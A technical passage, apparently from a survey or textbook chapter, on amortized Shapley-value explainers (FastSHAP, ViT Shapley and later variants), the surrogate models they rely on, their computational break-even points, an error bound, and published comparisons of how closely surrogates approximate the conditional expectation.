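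The last measure is paired sampling, which follows each subset $S$ with its complement, the features not in $S$. If a draw shows 3 of 12 features, the next one shows the other 9, so every feature is visible exactly once in each pair. In the two-feature example, a single pair contains both subsets required for the regression. On all four tabular datasets, pairing made the explainer more accurate for any number of subsets above one.

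Covert, Kim and Lee adapt FastSHAP to vision transformers, using 32 subsets per image and 100 passes through the training images. With the 9,469 training images of Imagenette, a ten-class subset of the ImageNet photograph collection, that comes to about 30 million queries. Marginal removal with 100 background records for each query would require about 3 billion runs of the original model.

### How many queries one pass replaces

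Jethani and colleagues tested FastSHAP by comparing its output with reference Shapley values, which they obtained by running KernelSHAP until it converged. They then counted the queries that other estimators needed to get as close to the reference values as FastSHAP did. They used the census data, a set of news articles with 60 features each, and a set of companies, some of which had gone bankrupt, with 96 features each.

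| Estimator | Queries per prediction to match FastSHAP |
|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 1,200–2,000 |
| KernelSHAP with paired sampling | 250–1,000 |
| Sampling random feature orders | 300–1,000 |
| Sampling feature orders, antithetical version | 200–500 |

The antithetical version draws its feature orders so that their errors partly cancel. For the census data, enumerating all subsets of the 12 features takes only 4,096 queries, so no fast method can save more than that. The potential saving is much larger with 60 or 96 features.

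The reference values come from the same surrogate that supplies FastSHAP's training signal. The comparison therefore measures how well the explainer approximates the Shapley values of the surrogate's predictions, but not how close those predictions are to the conditional expectation.

Another experiment separates the explainer's contribution from the surrogate's. Jethani and colleagues trained FastSHAP on data from a bank's marketing campaign with three value functions: the surrogate, marginal removal and baseline removal. With each, the other estimators needed at least 200 queries to match FastSHAP, and in some cases nearly 1,000. The explainer's speed in use therefore doesn't depend on the surrogate. The surrogate makes training computationally practical for an analyst who wants something other than a fixed baseline.

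The query counts are much larger for images. Covert, Kim and Lee compared their explainer, ViT Shapley, with KernelSHAP on 100 Imagenette images, each divided into 196 patches. KernelSHAP needed roughly 120,000 queries to match the accuracy of a single pass through the explainer, or about 40,000 with paired sampling.

These figures reflect how slowly KernelSHAP converges with 196 features more than how accurate the explainer is. The explainer's scores had a correlation with the converged KernelSHAP values of nearly 0.8 for the images' true class and nearly 0.7 on average for the other classes. Converged KernelSHAP also scored better than the explainer in tests that insert or delete the most important patches, but it took between 30 minutes and 2 hours per image, while the explainer takes about 10 milliseconds.

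An analyst who doubts a KernelSHAP explanation of an image can improve it by sampling more subsets, which isn't possible with a trained explainer. A team that has trained an explainer already has a surrogate, so it can run KernelSHAP on that surrogate to check the few explanations that matter most.

### A bound on the explainer's error

FastSHAP's proof covers the perfectly trained explainer. Covert, Kim and Lee add a theorem about imperfect ones. If the scores satisfy the constraint, then

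$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\phi(x,y;\theta)-\phi(v_{x,y})\rVert_2\big]\le\sqrt{2H_{d-1}\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta)-\mathcal{L}^*\big)}$$

The left side is the average distance between the explainer's scores and the true Shapley values. On the right, $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the loss that the true Shapley values would have, and $H_{d-1}$ is the harmonic number $1+\frac12+\dots+\frac{1}{d-1}$, which grows slowly with $d$ and is about 5.85 for 196 patches.

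The proof starts with the loss for one input, which is a bowl-shaped function of the $d$ scores. Among scores with the right total, the loss is lowest at the true Shapley values. Covert, Kim and Lee show that its curvature is at least $1/H_{d-1}$ in every direction, so scores whose loss is only slightly above the minimum must be close to the true Shapley values. Averaging over inputs gives the theorem.

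In the two-feature example, $H_1$ is 1. The true values, 0.3 and 0.2, have a loss of 0.04 rather than 0 because fitting the two subsets perfectly would require 0.5 and 0.4. The earlier corrected scores, 0.32 and 0.18, have a loss of 0.0404. The bound is $\sqrt{2\times0.0004}$, or about 0.028, which matches their actual distance from the true values.

This agreement is expected because, among scores with the right total, the loss has the same curvature in every direction. For a single input, the squared distance is therefore exactly $2H_{d-1}$ times the excess loss. The inequality comes only from averaging over inputs with different errors.

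In practice, $\mathcal{L}^*$ is unknown. Even perfect scores have a positive loss, because a sum of separate contributions can't reproduce interactions between features. Covert, Kim and Lee trained six versions of their explainer on Imagenette, varying the architecture and the starting weights, and the losses on test images ranged from 4.318 to 4.351. The lowest loss identifies the best version but doesn't show how far its scores are from the true values, since most of the 4.318 may be unavoidable. Surrogates have the same problem with their own loss. Covert, Kim and Lee therefore recommend using the loss to choose among explainers, and don't use the bound to report accuracy.

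### When training pays for itself

Jethani and colleagues timed their methods on two image datasets, using a single graphics processor of a type common in 2021. They included GradCAM for comparison, a popular method that uses a network's gradients to locate the image regions behind a prediction but doesn't estimate Shapley values.

| Minutes | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|
| Explain 1,000 images: FastSHAP | 0.04 | 0.04 |
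| Explain 1,000 images: KernelSHAP, zero baseline | 453.69 | 1,089.50 |
| Explain 1,000 images: KernelSHAP, surrogate | 460.10 | 586.12 |
| Explain 1,000 images: GradCAM | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Train FastSHAP | 693.57 | 146.49 |
| Train the surrogate alone | 362.03 | 73.22 |

FastSHAP's break-even point against another method is its training time divided by the time it saves per image. On CIFAR-10, training takes 693.57 minutes. FastSHAP saves 453.65 minutes per 1,000 images compared with KernelSHAP, so it breaks even after about 1,530 images. Compared with GradCAM, it saves only 0.34 minutes per 1,000 images, so it breaks even after about 2 million images, or 34 times the size of the whole dataset. On Imagenette, the break-even points are about 135 images against KernelSHAP and 560,000 against GradCAM.

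This assumes that the 693.57 minutes include the 362.03 for the surrogate, which Jethani and colleagues don't state outright. If the surrogate's time is extra, the break-even points for CIFAR-10 rise to about 2,330 images against KernelSHAP and 3.1 million against GradCAM. Either way, a team that would otherwise run KernelSHAP makes up the training time within a modest project, while a team satisfied with GradCAM probably never will.

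Training the surrogate also saves time only when there are enough images to explain. KernelSHAP with a surrogate took 0.46 minutes per CIFAR-10 image, so marginal removal with 100 background records would take about 46 minutes per image if time grows in proportion to the number of model runs. The time saved would then exceed the surrogate's training time after 8 images. With 10 background records, this would take about 87 images. Compared with a fixed baseline, the surrogate would never save time.

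The comparison, if anything, favors KernelSHAP. Jethani and colleagues ran it with the default settings of a popular software package, which sample 2,440 subsets for an image of 196 regions. Covert, Kim and Lee found that KernelSHAP needed more than 100,000 samples to converge on their vision transformers. The two papers used different classifiers, but 2,440 samples probably left Jethani and colleagues' scores noisy as well.

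ViT Shapley's explainer took about 19 hours to train on Imagenette. KernelSHAP with paired sampling needs 40,000 queries per image to match the explainer's accuracy, which takes about 4 minutes at roughly 10,000 queries a minute. It could therefore explain about 285 images in the time it took to train the explainer, or about 570 if it ran on one graphics processor, since training used two. The 19 hours don't include training the surrogate.

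The same paper also gives times for GradCAM, which depend heavily on the number of classes because GradCAM needs a separate gradient calculation for each one. With Imagenette's ten classes, GradCAM took 276 milliseconds per image and the explainer took 10, so the time saved would exceed the explainer's 19 hours of training after roughly 260,000 images. On MURA, a collection of X-rays labelled normal or abnormal, GradCAM took only 26 milliseconds and the explainer took 60 hours to train. Recovering that training time would take 13.5 million images, and MURA contains about 40,000. Reading the attention weights in the transformer's last layer takes less than 7 milliseconds, so the explainer is slower than that method even after training.

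These figures are from 2021 and 2022, but later hardware speeds up both sides of the comparison. In *FW-Shapley*, Panda, Tandon and Balasubramanian (2025) report that FastSHAP took 1.42 seconds to explain 1,000 small images of house numbers and GradCAM took 17.89 seconds, both on an older graphics processor and a smaller network. FastSHAP therefore saves about 0.016 seconds per image, so it must explain about 219,000 images to make up for each hour of training.

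Jethani and colleagues also trained explainers on less data. One trained on a quarter of the Imagenette images still did better than most other methods in tests that remove image regions, and one trained on a tenth remained competitive.

### Later estimators, with and without a surrogate

FW-Shapley keeps the surrogate but trains the explainer to estimate weighted Shapley values, which emphasise either small or large subsets instead of treating all sizes equally. Panda and colleagues derive a regression for these values that holds approximately when there are many features. The explainer trains in the same way as FastSHAP and is equally fast. On average, FW-Shapley scored 27% higher than FastSHAP in a test that reveals the most important pixels first.

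Their surrogate may be weakest on the nearly empty and nearly full subsets, which the weighted values emphasise. They train it with what they call a uniformly random sampler. If that means a coin flip for each pixel, almost all the masks show about half the image, and the surrogate hardly ever trains on those subsets.

Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Amortization*, drop FastSHAP's special loss. They run KernelSHAP briefly on every image, which takes little compute but gives noisy Shapley values, and train the explainer to predict these values with an ordinary squared error. The explainer learns the mean of its noisy targets, just as a surrogate learns an average, and that mean is the true Shapley value if the noise averages to zero. Such noise slows training, but a systematic bias makes the explainer learn the wrong function. Consistent with this, labels from an estimator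 with a known bias gave poor results in the experiments.

With training labels from as few as 512 sampled subsets per image, the explainer's scores were much more accurate than the labels themselves. Across the label qualities tested, its error was similar to that of KernelSHAP with 10,000 to 40,000 samples. The reference values used to measure error came from a million samples.

*Stochastic Amortization* also makes training an explainer worthwhile for far fewer images. In one comparison, KernelSHAP used 2,440 samples per image, while the explainer learned from labels made with 2,257, and the difference covered the computation for training it. With the same total computation, the explainer was more accurate for every dataset size tested, from 250 images to 10,000. The total includes only the labels and the explainer's training, so a surrogate would require additional computation. FastSHAP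 reached similar accuracy with the same amount of computation.

This method needs a prediction for each subset of features, but the prediction doesn't have to come from a surrogate. Covert and colleagues don't specify how to obtain it, and mention average values and attention masking as possibilities.

*OperatorSHAP* (Stiller, Czaja and colleagues, 2026) extends FastSHAP to neural operators. Neural operators predict how a physical system, such as a flow of air or water, develops from its initial state, and they accept measurements on any grid of points. An ordinary explainer has a fixed number of outputs, so it cannot handle a change of grid. OperatorSHAP's explainer is a neural operator too, and it returns a continuous map of scores that can be added up over any region.

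The method replaces removed features with a baseline value, usually zero, and trains no surrogate on masked inputs. Stiller and colleagues use the word "surrogate" for the neural operator, which stands in for a numerical simulation. They acknowledge that a zero baseline sometimes creates physically implausible inputs on which the model predicts badly, but they use it in most cases because it is simple to interpret and lets them compare samples. They also examine other baselines.

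On a simple equation for fluid flow with 1,024 grid points, the explainer's scores had a median correlation of 0.900 with the reference values, compared with 0.050 for KernelSHAP with 2,048 queries and 0.958 for Integrated Gradients. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's gradients along a path from the baseline to the input and needs no training. On the problems where it was as faithful as OperatorSHAP, it took at most about twice as long per explanation. However, its scores were all zero when the output was a yes-or-no decision, because such an output has no useful gradient.

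Stiller and colleagues calculate that OperatorSHAP must produce 11,000 to 370,000 explanations before it saves computation, measured in model evaluations rather than time. The number depends on the physical system and the estimator it replaces. They expect hardly anyone outside industry to want that many explanations of one unchanged model, and see the main users as companies that monitor a deployed model or attach an explanation to every prediction.

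### Paying again for every new model

Using a surrogate makes it more important that the model stays unchanged. KernelSHAP with marginal removal has no training phase, so an analyst can apply it to an updated model immediately. With FastSHAP, an updated model needs a new surrogate, and the explainer must then be retrained because its target depends on the surrogate.

The break-even count restarts from zero whenever the model is retrained. A team that retrains its image classifier every month, with running times like those on CIFAR-10, would have to explain about 1,530 images a month to save time over KernelSHAP and 2 million to save time over GradCAM. It could start the new surrogate and explainer from the old weights, which should shorten training when the update is small.

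Teams that compare many candidate models before choosing one need to train a separate surrogate and explainer for each candidate. For 20 candidates, training would take 20 times 693.57 minutes, or about 231 hours. KernelSHAP with a zero baseline would explain 100 predictions from each candidate in about 15 hours total. Although that makes 2,000 explanations, the break-even point of 1,530 applies to each model separately, and each needs only 100.

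## The case that a surrogate explains a different model

Once a team has trained a surrogate and an explainer, it could delete the original model $f$ without changing the explanations. The default version of FastSHAP, by Jethani and colleagues, does not run $f$ after training the surrogate. A critic can fairly ask why its explanations count as explanations of $f$.

The objection combines three claims, and each calls for a different answer.

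- The surrogate is another network with its own fitting errors. It may disagree with $f$ even on the complete input, where nothing needs estimating.
- Errors stack. The explainer learns from $g$ and adds errors of its own, and its theoretical guarantee measures the distance to the Shapley values of $g$, not to those of $f$.
- The surrogate learns only from real data. If a developer changed $f$ only on inputs that never occur, the surrogate's training targets would stay the same, so $g$ cannot show what $f$ does there.

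More data and better training reduce the fitting errors and the stacked errors. Even a perfect surrogate would be restricted to real data, and researchers disagree about whether this is a defect.

### What a fitting error does to the scores

In the two-feature example, the conditional expectation is 0.5 with nothing visible, 1 with only $x_1$ visible, 0.9 with only $x_2$ visible and 1 with both visible. Suppose a trained surrogate gets the first two values right but returns 0.8 with only $x_2$ visible and 0.95 with both visible.

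Feature $x_1$ now raises the prediction from 0.5 to 1 when it comes first and from 0.8 to 0.95 when it comes second. Its Shapley value is the mean of 0.5 and 0.15, which is 0.325. Feature $x_2$ raises the prediction by 0.3 when it comes first and lowers it by 0.05 when it comes second, so its value is 0.125. The correct values were 0.3 and 0.2. The new values add up to 0.45, but revealing both features raises $f$'s prediction by 0.5.

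The Shapley value of a sum is the sum of the Shapley values, so the effect of each error can be worked out separately:

| Error in $g$ | Effect on $x_1$ | Effect on $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 too low with only $x_2$ visible | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| 0.05 too low with both visible | −0.025 | −0.025 |
| Both errors | +0.025 | −0.075 |

The same pattern holds for any number of features. An error on the complete input spreads equally over all features, so it changes the total but not the ranking. An error on a partly visible input moves credit between the visible and hidden features without changing the total.

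Checking that the scores add up to $f$'s rise therefore catches only errors on the complete and empty inputs. Suppose $g$ were exact on both but returned 0.94 for $x_1$ alone and 0.97 for $x_2$ alone. The Shapley values would be 0.235 for $x_1$ and 0.265 for $x_2$. They add up to $f$'s rise of 0.5, but they rank $x_2$ above $x_1$ even though $f$ does not use $x_2$.

A Shapley value averages differences between pairs of predictions, so if every prediction of $g$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the conditional expectation, no Shapley value is off by more than $2\varepsilon$. The error reaches $2\varepsilon$ for a feature when $g$ is $\varepsilon$ too high whenever that feature is visible and $\varepsilon$ too low whenever it is hidden. For an image with 196 patches, where the probability of the true class rises from 0.1 with every patch hidden to 1 with every patch visible, the average Shapley value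 is about 0.0046. Prediction errors of 0.01 could shift one patch's value by up to 0.02, more than four times that average. Systematic errors, such as consistently overrating one kind of patch, are the harmful ones, because errors that vary haphazardly from subset to subset mostly cancel.

### An extension of $f$ in theory

An extension of $f$ must agree with $f$ when all features are visible. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert et al.) does not list surrogates among the removal methods that fail to be extensions. This is correct for an ideal surrogate, because averaging $f$ over inputs that agree on every feature gives $f(x)$. But the surrogate in the example returns 0.95 where $f$ returns 1, so it is not an extension of $f$ by the paper's definition.

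They also prove that, for a fixed data distribution, the conditional expectation is the only extension of a classifier whose predictions together obey the rules of probability. This is a strong argument for using it as the surrogate's target, but a trained network can miss the target and break those rules. In the example, 45 of the 50 records with $x_2 = 1$ are (1,1), for which the surrogate returns 0.95. Its average over the 50 complete records is therefore at least 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, whatever it returns for the other five. To obey the rules, it would have to return that average when only $x_2 = 1$ is visible, but it returns 0.8, so its outputs are incompatible with one another as well as disagreeing with $f$.

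An analyst could test this, but on real data the test is easy only for the empty input, where the surrogate's output should equal its average output over all complete records. Testing other subsets requires records that match on the visible features, and the analyst trained a surrogate because such records are scarce.

### Partial repairs

The simplest repair is to use $f$ itself for the complete input. In the example, this replaces 0.95 with 1, and the Shapley values become 0.35 and 0.15, which add up to 0.5. It takes almost no extra computation, because the analyst already has the prediction that needs explaining.

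But the repair leaves the 0.8 in place. The score of $x_2$ moves closer to its correct value of 0.2, while the score of $x_1$ moves further from 0.3. Together, their distance from the correct values falls only from 0.079 to 0.071. In general, the repair adds $(f(x) - g(x))/d$ to every score. This corrects the total but leaves the ranking unchanged, including any mistakes in it.

An analyst can make a similar repair for the empty input by computing the average of $f$ over the dataset once. Richman and Wüthrich instead include both known values in the surrogate's training, which brings $g$ close to them but does not make it match exactly.

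A surrogate that starts from the weights of $f$ is identical to $f$ at first, but training changes it. Covert, Kim and Lee trained their original classifiers for 25 passes through the data and then the surrogates for 50, at the same learning rate. Fine-tuning on masked images is useful only if it changes the network, and nothing guarantees that the network's predictions for complete images will stay the same.

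An analyst can also run $f$ and $g$ on each complete input and withhold the explanation when they disagree. This would catch the 0.95, but it would miss a surrogate that copies $f$ well on complete inputs and estimates averages badly. Such a surrogate is possible because $g$ only has to match one output of $f$ on a complete input, whereas on a nearly empty one it has to average $f$'s outputs over the possible values of the hidden part.

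Training several surrogates from different starting weights partially checks their predictions on partly visible inputs. If the surrogates disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but even if they agree they may share an error, for example because all of them were trained on too few records of some unusual kind. Each additional surrogate also takes as much computation to train as the first.

Repeating the calculation with a single surrogate gives the analyst no new information, because $g$ returns the same 0.8 every time. With marginal removal, the analyst can repeat the calculation with different background records to see how noisy the average is, and use more records to reduce the noise. But an analyst who switches from the surrogate to marginal removal has to accept its hybrid inputs.

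### How the errors stack

An explainer adds another approximation. Write $\phi(\bar f)$ for the Shapley values of the conditional expectation, $\phi(g)$ for those of the surrogate, and $\hat\phi$ for the explainer's scores. Then

$$\lVert \hat\phi - \phi(\bar f)\rVert \;\le\; \lVert \hat\phi - \phi(g)\rVert + \lVert \phi(g) - \phi(\bar f)\rVert$$

Covert, Kim and Lee's theorem about imperfect explainers bounds the first term on the right. When the value function is a surrogate, the "exact Shapley values" in the theorem are those of $g$. The second term does not appear in the explainer's loss. An explainer that minimizes this loss on the example surrogate returns 0.325 and 0.125.

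Two imperfect explainers for the same surrogate might return different scores, one giving 0.31 and 0.14 and the other 0.34 and 0.11. Both pairs add up to 0.45 and lie 0.021 from the surrogate's Shapley values, so they score equally on any test against $g$. But the first pair is 0.061 from the correct values of 0.3 and 0.2, while the second is 0.098 away. The first is also closer than the surrogate's exact Shapley values, which are 0.079 away, because its error happens to offset part of the surrogate's. Nobody could know this without the conditional expectation.

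The step that makes the scores add up has the same limitation. It adjusts them to sum to $g(x) - g(\emptyset)$, which is 0.45 here, and so builds one of the surrogate's errors into the scores. An analyst can correct the total afterwards using $f(x)$, with one addition per feature. This brings the two explainers within 0.049 and 0.092 of the correct values, but most of the error remains.

Developers who choose among explainers by their loss, as Covert, Kim and Lee recommend, also rely on $g$. In Covert, Kim and Lee's pipeline, the surrogate starts as a copy of the original classifier. The explainer starts as a copy of the surrogate with new output layers, and the surrogate's weights were the starting point that worked best.

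Running KernelSHAP on the surrogate $g$ tests how well the explainer matches $g$, but not how well $g$ matches $f$. On the example surrogate, KernelSHAP converges to 0.325 and 0.125, and more samples only make those estimates more precise.

### Related criticisms in print

In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert and colleagues raise a similar objection to training a separate model for every subset of features. They note that this approach technically extends the model trained on all the features, since that model is one of the set, but that the predictions for smaller subsets "are not based on" it. Chen and colleagues share this complaint.

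The criticism applies less strongly to a surrogate, because a surrogate is trained on $f$'s outputs. If $f$ were replaced by a worse model, the surrogate's predictions for the smaller subsets would change, while those of separate models trained on the labels would stay the same.

*Explaining by Removing* also complicates the criticism. Covert and colleagues expect separate models to approximate the conditional expectation best, because each has a simple task, provided that all the models are optimal and there are few enough features to train them. So the method whose predictions depend least on $f$ might come closest to the quantity that is supposed to describe $f$. This is possible because a network trained on the labels matches the average of $f$ when $f$ outputs the true probabilities, as an optimal model does. If $f$ makes mistakes, the separate models don't reproduce them, so they are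 poorly suited to finding those mistakes.

Chen and colleagues also list a drawback of the conditional distribution: it spreads credit among correlated features even if the model does not use all of them. This happens with an exact conditional expectation too, as when $x_2$ received 0.2, so a better surrogate would not prevent it.

Covert, Kim and Lee distinguish models that represent $f$ from models that do not. In one experiment, they removed the patches that an explanation rated most important and recorded how fast accuracy fell. They made the predictions in several ways, including with the surrogate, which they describe as giving the original classifier's best-effort prediction. They also used an evaluator model, trained directly on masked images and their labels, whose predictions they call "disconnected from the original model". On this view, a network's training target connects it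 to $f$. A proponent of the objection can reply that this connection is only as good as the fit, so a badly fitted surrogate can be further from $f$ than a good evaluator is.

They hold other methods to a similar standard. They decided against tests that compare explanations with image regions people have marked as important, arguing that such tests measure what a model should depend on rather than what it does depend on. The same reasoning makes it important to know how far $g$ departs from $f$.

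### Training the original model with missing inputs

A developer can avoid needing a surrogate by hiding random features while training the original model. The original model then handles partial inputs, so $f(x_S)$ can serve directly as the value function.

During this training, each input comes with its true label $y$ instead of another network's output. Among the records that look the same after masking, the labels may differ, and for a classifier trained with the usual cross-entropy loss the average loss is

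$$-\sum_y p(y \mid x_S)\,\log f_y(x_S) \;=\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y \mid x_S)\,\|\,f(x_S)\big) + \text{a constant}$$

The constant does not depend on $f$, so the loss is lowest when $f(x_S) = p(y \mid x_S)$, the true probability of each label given the visible features. With squared error, the network instead learns the average label given those features. As with a surrogate, the mask must be independent of the data. Covert and colleagues point out that INVASE, an earlier method that trains a model on inputs with missing features, breaks this condition, which may make its predictions inaccurate.

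Suppose a network trained this way outputs 0.5 with nothing visible, 1 with only $x_1$ visible, 0.8 with only $x_2$ visible and 1 with both. Its Shapley values are 0.35 for $x_1$ and 0.15 for $x_2$, the same as those of the repaired surrogate. But the surrogate's 0.8 was a wrong estimate of $f$'s average, while here 0.8 is $f$'s own output for that input. It may be a poor estimate of $p(y \mid x_S)$, but it does not misrepresent the model.

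This removes the fitting error between $f$ and $g$, and the scores add up to a difference between two outputs of $f$. An explainer can train on $f$ directly, so the only remaining error is its own. However, the masked predictions may not reveal how the model behaves in use, when it receives complete inputs. Only the labels and the shared weights link its outputs for complete inputs to its outputs for masked ones, so a network with enough capacity could process the two kinds of input quite differently.

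Covert, Kim and Lee repeated their main comparison on Imagenette with a classifier trained this way and no surrogate. The table gives the results beside those from the version with a surrogate. Insertion reveals patches from most to least important and averages the probability of the true class along the way, so higher is better. Deletion removes them in that order, so lower is better. Faithfulness is the correlation between the scores of a set of patches and the change in the prediction when that set is removed. RISE scores a patch by the average prediction over random masks that show it, and LRP passes the prediction backwards through the network's layers.

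| | Surrogate: insertion | Surrogate: deletion | Surrogate: faithfulness | Masked training: insertion | Masked training: deletion | Masked training: faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Shapley | 0.985 | 0.691 | 0.711 | 0.988 | 0.736 | 0.605 |
| RISE | 0.977 | 0.860 | 0.704 | 0.982 | 0.793 | 0.599 |
| LRP | 0.967 | 0.779 | 0.705 | 0.972 | 0.806 | 0.603 |
| Random order | 0.951 | 0.951 | – | 0.957 | 0.957 | – |

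ViT Shapley leads both with and without a surrogate. Its lead in faithfulness is within the margin of error in both settings, and its lead in deletion over the next-best method is 0.057 without a surrogate and 0.088 with one. Its advantage over other explanation methods therefore doesn't come from the surrogate. This comparison can't test whether the surrogate's explanations are right for the original classifier, because the two halves of the table concern different classifiers.

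Masked training may make the model less accurate on complete inputs, because the network must use part of its capacity for partial inputs that it will never receive once deployed. If the number of visible patches is uniform between 0 and 196, only one training image in 197 is complete. A developer could add more complete images, as Richman and Wüthrich do for their surrogate, but the model would then train less on nearly empty inputs.

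Covert, Kim and Lee don't compare the accuracy of the two classifiers on complete images. The random-order rows offer a little indirect evidence. As patches appear in random order, the average probability of the true class is 0.957 for the classifier trained with masking and 0.951 for the surrogate, so the two are about equally good on partial images. Imagenette's ten classes are easy to tell apart, though, and the two could differ more on a harder task.

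The greater limitation is that masked training comes too late for a model already in use. A bank that wants to explain last year's loan decisions could train a new model with masking, but the new model would have different weights and would decide some cases differently. The objection that the explanation describes a different model would apply most strongly here, because the new model learned from the labels and not from the old model's outputs. An outside auditor who can only send inputs to the model and read its predictions cannot retrain it, but can collect enough predictions to train a surrogate.

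## How close trained surrogates come to the conditional expectation

An auditor who trains a surrogate on a model's recorded predictions can measure its test loss, the average squared difference between $g(x_S)$ and $f(x)$ on held-out records. This loss includes the variance of $f$'s output among inputs that look the same after masking, which no surrogate can remove. Only the loss above that minimum measures how far the surrogate is from the conditional expectation, and the minimum is unknown for most real data.

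Two weaker conclusions hold even when the floor is unknown. The floor is never negative, so the excess is at most the test loss. When two methods predict for the same records and subsets, the excess of the method with the higher loss is at least the difference between their test losses. For example, if a surrogate has a test loss of 0.02 and marginal removal has 0.06, the surrogate's typical error (the square root of its excess) is at most 0.14, and that of marginal removal is at least 0.20.

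Errors on different subsets can cancel in the Shapley formula, as Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*, so even a known excess does not determine how wrong the Shapley values are. In the two-feature example, the correct predictions are 1 with only $x_1$ visible and 0.9 with only $x_2$ visible, and the Shapley values are 0.3 and 0.2. A surrogate that returns 0.9 and 0.8 is too low by 0.1 both times but gives the same Shapley values. A surrogate that returns 0.9 and 1 has errors of the same size, but its Shapley values are 0.2 and 0.3, which puts the features in the wrong order.

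In simulations where Olsen and colleagues could compute both test loss and the accuracy of the Shapley values, methods with a low test loss also tended to have accurate Shapley values, though the two rankings did not match exactly.

### A survey with a known floor

Frye and colleagues provide the cleanest measurement of how far a surrogate is from the conditional expectation, using a drug-use survey. Its ten features are yes-or-no answers, so many records match on any set of visible features, and they could average the original model's outputs over those matches. They compared a surrogate with marginal removal and with their generative model of the data.

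| Drug survey | Test loss | Excess above the floor | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | 0.0441 ± 0.0002 | 0.0005 | 0.02 |
| Generative model | 0.0536 ± 0.0007 | 0.0100 | 0.10 |
| Marginal removal | 0.0634 | 0.0198 | 0.14 |
| Floor | 0.0436 | 0 | 0 |

The surrogate's test loss is only about a sixth lower than the generative model's, but its excess loss is 20 times smaller than the generative model's and 40 times smaller than marginal removal's. Since $f$ outputs a probability here, the surrogate was typically off by about 2 percentage points and marginal removal by 14.

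The ± figures are standard deviations over ten training runs with the same settings. The surrogate's excess is only two and a half times its standard deviation, so the data don't support a more precise figure than "about 0.0005". Runs with similar losses can still produce different explanations, because two surrogates can have the same average error but make their mistakes on different people.

This was an easy test for a surrogate. Each feature is yes, no or hidden, so there are 59,049 possible masked inputs, and a network with two layers of 512 units can fit a table of that size closely. Frye and colleagues also compared Shapley values averaged over the dataset with the true averages and found broad agreement, but averaging can cancel errors in individual explanations.

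The other three datasets have no known floor. The abalone data contain physical measurements of sea snails, and the model predicts whether each snail is younger or older than the median age. The census data concern income, and MNIST contains handwritten digits.

| Test loss | Surrogate | Generative model | Marginal removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, 8 features | 0.0200 ± 0.0001 | 0.0293 ± 0.0009 | 0.0647 |
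| Census, 13 features | 0.0250 ± 0.0001 | 0.0300 ± 0.0006 | 0.0344 |
| MNIST, 784 pixels | 0.0121 ± 0.0001 | 0.0257 ± 0.0005 | 0.0448 |

The surrogate does better in every row, by margins far larger than the spread between runs. On MNIST, marginal removal has a typical error of at least 0.18, while the surrogate's is at most 0.11. That upper limit is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because the loss averages over ten digits and $f$ gives most of them a probability near zero. Even a surrogate that always returned 0.1 for every digit would have a loss of only about 0.09. The trained surrogate does much better than that, but its loss of 0.0121 could be nearly all floor or nearly all error.

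The surrogate also took less computation to use than the other learned method, the generative model, which has to average $f$ over many samples for each subset. Frye and colleagues needed about a tenth as many model evaluations with the surrogate to reach the same standard error.

### Simulated data with known answers

Olsen and colleagues ran a much broader comparison, in which surrogates performed less well. They drew records with eight features from a multivariate normal distribution. Neighbouring features had a correlation of 0, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9, and features further apart in the list were less correlated. For such data, formulas give the distribution of the hidden features for any visible values, so the researchers could draw thousands of completions from it and average $f$ over them to estimate the true conditional expectation as precisely as they liked.

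They fitted original models to 1,000 records, using response formulas that ranged from a weighted sum to ones with cosines and products of pairs of features. They then explained 250 predictions with each method and measured the average absolute error of the Shapley values. Some methods used marginal removal, sampling from a distribution of an assumed shape (such as the normal), or generative models, including a network called VAEAC that extends the generative model of Frye and colleagues. The rest used regression, with either a separate model for each subset of features or a single surrogate for all subsets.

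With eight features, fitting one regression per subset requires 254 models, since the full and empty subsets need none. These regressions learn from $f$'s outputs, unlike separate models trained on the true labels. Each one therefore has the same target as a surrogate, but for a single subset.

The single surrogate can be any kind of regression model, not just a neural network. Olsen and colleagues made this possible by writing out the masking as a table. Each record appears once for each subset of features, with zeros in place of the hidden features and extra columns marking which ones are hidden. For 1,000 records, the table has 254,000 rows with 8 features and 65,534,000 with 16.

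Neural networks don't need the whole table, because they can draw new subsets at every training step. The study included two neural surrogates:

- The Shapley-weighted surrogate follows the recipe of Frye and colleagues. It draws subsets with their weights from the Shapley formula and fills hidden features with an out-of-range value.
- The coin-flip surrogate is a new design. It hides each feature with probability one half, trains on each subset together with its complement, fills hidden features with zero and receives the mask as extra inputs.

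When the features were correlated, the methods that assumed a normal distribution were usually the most accurate, as expected on normal data. For the plain weighted sum, a linear regression per subset did even better, because the true conditional expectation is linear there. Generative models were generally the next most accurate at moderate correlation, but at a correlation of 0.9 the more flexible of the per-subset regressions did better than them. The surrogates were mostly less accurate than all of these, and in the simplest setting they and marginal removal were the least precise. Marginal removal was among the best methods when the features were independent, but often the worst when they were strongly correlated.

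The ranking changed little when the researchers used 100, 5,000 or 20,000 training records, or explained a random forest instead of a smooth model. On data from a skewed, heavy-tailed distribution, the methods that assumed a normal distribution became less accurate, and only a method that assumed the correct type of distribution did better than VAEAC.

The coin-flip version was generally the best of the surrogates and beat the Shapley-weighted version in most settings. The two networks also differ in how they mark hidden features, in the pairing of subsets and in their architecture, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped. It also doesn't resolve the concern about using coin flips on inputs with many features, because with only eight features, coin flips still leave exactly one visible in 3% of draws.

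The regression methods, including the surrogates, had middling results even though Olsen and colleagues tuned these methods' settings and left the generative and distribution-based methods at their defaults.

### Processor time on a small table

Trained surrogates produce explanations quickly, but the neural ones took hours to train on this small dataset. The table gives processor times for one of the simulations, in which the correlation was 0.5 and the original model was smooth and slow to run.

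| Method | Training | Explaining 250 predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling from a normal distribution | none | 37 minutes |
| VAEAC | 56 seconds | 38 minutes |
| One smooth regression per subset | 1 minute 39 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| Boosted-tree surrogate | 39 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| Random-forest surrogate | 1 hour 6 minutes | 8 seconds |
| Coin-flip surrogate | 7 hours 32 minutes | 1.9 seconds |
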